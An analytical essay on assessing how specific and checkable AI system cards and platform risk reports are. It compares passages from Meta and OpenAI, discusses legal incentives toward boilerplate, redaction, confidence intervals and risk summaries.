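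Readers can look for findings that reflect badly on a company in how it responds to its own incidents. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic explained one of its risk judgements by citing its "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures", which a developer that had found no problems would have had no reason to write.

Changelog entries vary in usefulness even within one document. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic listed corrections that included the wrong model name on figures in three sections and a wrong setting for one test, alongside a switch to American spelling. In its log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recorded that it had updated some alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. Because OpenAI kept the old results, readers can compare the two sets.

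A company may also drop a promise without listing the change. LinkedIn removed references to earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity from its risk report, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*. Readers can look for such deletions by running comparison software on the copies Open Terms Archive keeps.

A company's account of its consultations is a good place to look for a decision it changed. ECNL wants platforms to explain what feedback they received and how it shaped their response. A company could truthfully write "We met 40 organisations" even if it had ignored all of them. "Two youth groups objected to the new messaging feature, so we switched it off for users under 16" is more informative because it would be false if the company had done nothing.

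Companies rarely say how much they withhold, though it would often be safe to do so. To use invented numbers, a developer could write that it ran 31 biology tests and published 24, and that the model reached the danger threshold in two of the seven it withheld. This would give an attacker little help, but readers would learn that the published results made the model look safer than the full set did.

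It is better to apply these tests to the evidence for a document's main conclusion, usually the sentence that calls a risk low or acceptable, than to add them up into a score out of eight. A company could pass most of the tests on minor subjects and fail on the subject that matters.

### Two passages from 2026

In Facebook's 2026 risk assessment, Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then lists its responses, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company.

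| Test | Meta on minors | OpenAI on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in advance | Partly: the guidelines are public, but "integrated" has no measure | Yes: the level comes from its safety framework |
| Result against the author | No | Yes, with a reservation |
| Number with a denominator | No | No |
| Change and its reason | No | Yes: OpenAI's first model at this level |
| Altered decision | No | Yes: tighter internal security and limited access |
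| Reviewer's dissent | No | No |
| Count of withheld material | No | No |
| A way to check | No | Partly: approved users can test the model, but not OpenAI's internal security |

However, a dangerous ability can also be a selling point, so OpenAI had something to gain from announcing that Astra was exceptionally good at hacking. But OpenAI also said before the launch that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. A developer that only wanted publicity would probably have avoided a label that kept customers from its best feature.

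This comparison covers only two passages, and Meta may give details elsewhere in its report. OpenAI's passage also has a weak part, where the company writes that it "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful hacking. It could have written this whether successful attacks had fallen by 90% or by 10%.

A platform could replace "fully integrated" with a passage like this, in which all the facts are invented:

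> Forty recommendations in the guidelines apply to this service. By 30 June 2026 the company had adopted 31 and partly adopted six. It rejected three, for the reasons in Annex B. In March it stopped suggesting adults' accounts to users under 16. In random samples of 50,000 of these users' accounts, the share that received a message from an unknown adult in a week fell from 4.1% to 2.6%. The company missed the 2% target in last year's report, so it has postponed a new group-chat feature for this age group. The outside reviewer thinks the company should also have stopped suggesting adults' accounts to 16- and 17-year-olds. The company disagrees because many of them use the service to look for work. This report leaves out two of the company's nine detection methods, but the Commission has full descriptions of all nine.

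This passes all eight tests in about 150 words. A company that had only updated its help pages couldn't publish it without inventing figures, and an auditor could repeat the sampling. The fall from 4.1% to 2.6% might still have other causes, such as a change in how teenagers use the service, so a randomised experiment would have provided stronger evidence.

OpenAI could fix its weak phrase with a sentence or two. For example, it could write that outside testers built a working exploit in 52 of 400 separate tasks with the old protections and in nine with the new ones, against a target of five. It could then explain which uses would stay restricted until it met the target.

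### What specificity costs, and how to reduce the cost

A precise passage can create legal risk. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* draws on more than 500 American court opinions in cases where shareholders accused a company of misleading forecasts. A 1995 law gives a company some protection if its forecast came with "meaningful" warnings. Congress meant to exclude boilerplate, but judges were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate if they were longer and less specific. One judge cited the length of Motorola's risk factors, which ran to more than eight pages. Another approved a company's wording partly because it was "virtually identical" to wording an earlier court had accepted.

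These results cover only companies that shareholders had sued, and they don't prove that vagueness caused the favourable rulings. But vagueness could plausibly have helped, because judges most often faulted companies for leaving out an important risk, and a vague warning covers more of what might go wrong.

Legal protection for candid statements could therefore backfire by rewarding boilerplate. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the compulsory risk section may count as a meaningful warning and so legally protect a company's forecasts. A law on safety documents could avoid this problem by protecting only statements that include their evidence and main uncertainties. A developer that published its test results and honestly misjudged them would then have more legal protection than one that wrote only that risks might exist.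 Regulators could also reduce fines for faults that a company disclosed before anyone else found them.

Competitors can use detailed disclosures too. Hope and colleagues found that companies with heavy research spending wrote less specific risk sections, and that specificity measurably affected share prices only among companies without such spending. AI developers spend heavily on research, so even honest ones are likely to be somewhat vague. Protecting research from competitors is a better reason to withhold a filter's design than its failure rate.

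The usual way to protect details that could help criminals is to give regulators a fuller version and publish the rest. Anthropic links its September card to a redacted public copy of its August 2026 Risk Report. A redacted copy is better than a separate summary because readers can't tell where a summary leaves things out.

Regulators who hold a fuller version of a report may also refuse to release any of it. When someone asked the European Commission for a platform's risk assessment report, the Commission applied a general presumption against releasing it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that this was maladministration. The DSA delays publication until after the audit, but the Ombudsman said the Commission must still consider earlier requests on their merits and consult the platform if unsure. AI law could set a similar rule for Model Reports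 and make each cut to the public version expire on a set date unless the developer justifies it again.

Specific figures can also make a result look more certain than it is. If a filter fails in three of 200 independent trials, its observed failure rate is 1.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. A developer should publish the counts and the interval, and avoid decimal places in risk ratings based on judgement.

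Even accurate detail can reassure people more than it should. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which people were more willing to invest when a company was specific about the causes of a risk, because the risk felt more knowable, and less willing when it was specific about the consequences. A company that wants to seem safe therefore has a reason to explain at length how a harm could arise and say little about how bad it would be. Readers can guard against this by checking that the document gives figures for both.

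Finally, specific documents can be long. The SEC now requires a two-page summary from companies whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes a study that compares this summary with a design that links each risk to the related line in the accounts and back. AI developers could similarly link each conclusion in a system card's summary to the test results behind it, so that readers would quickly notice any conclusion without supporting results.
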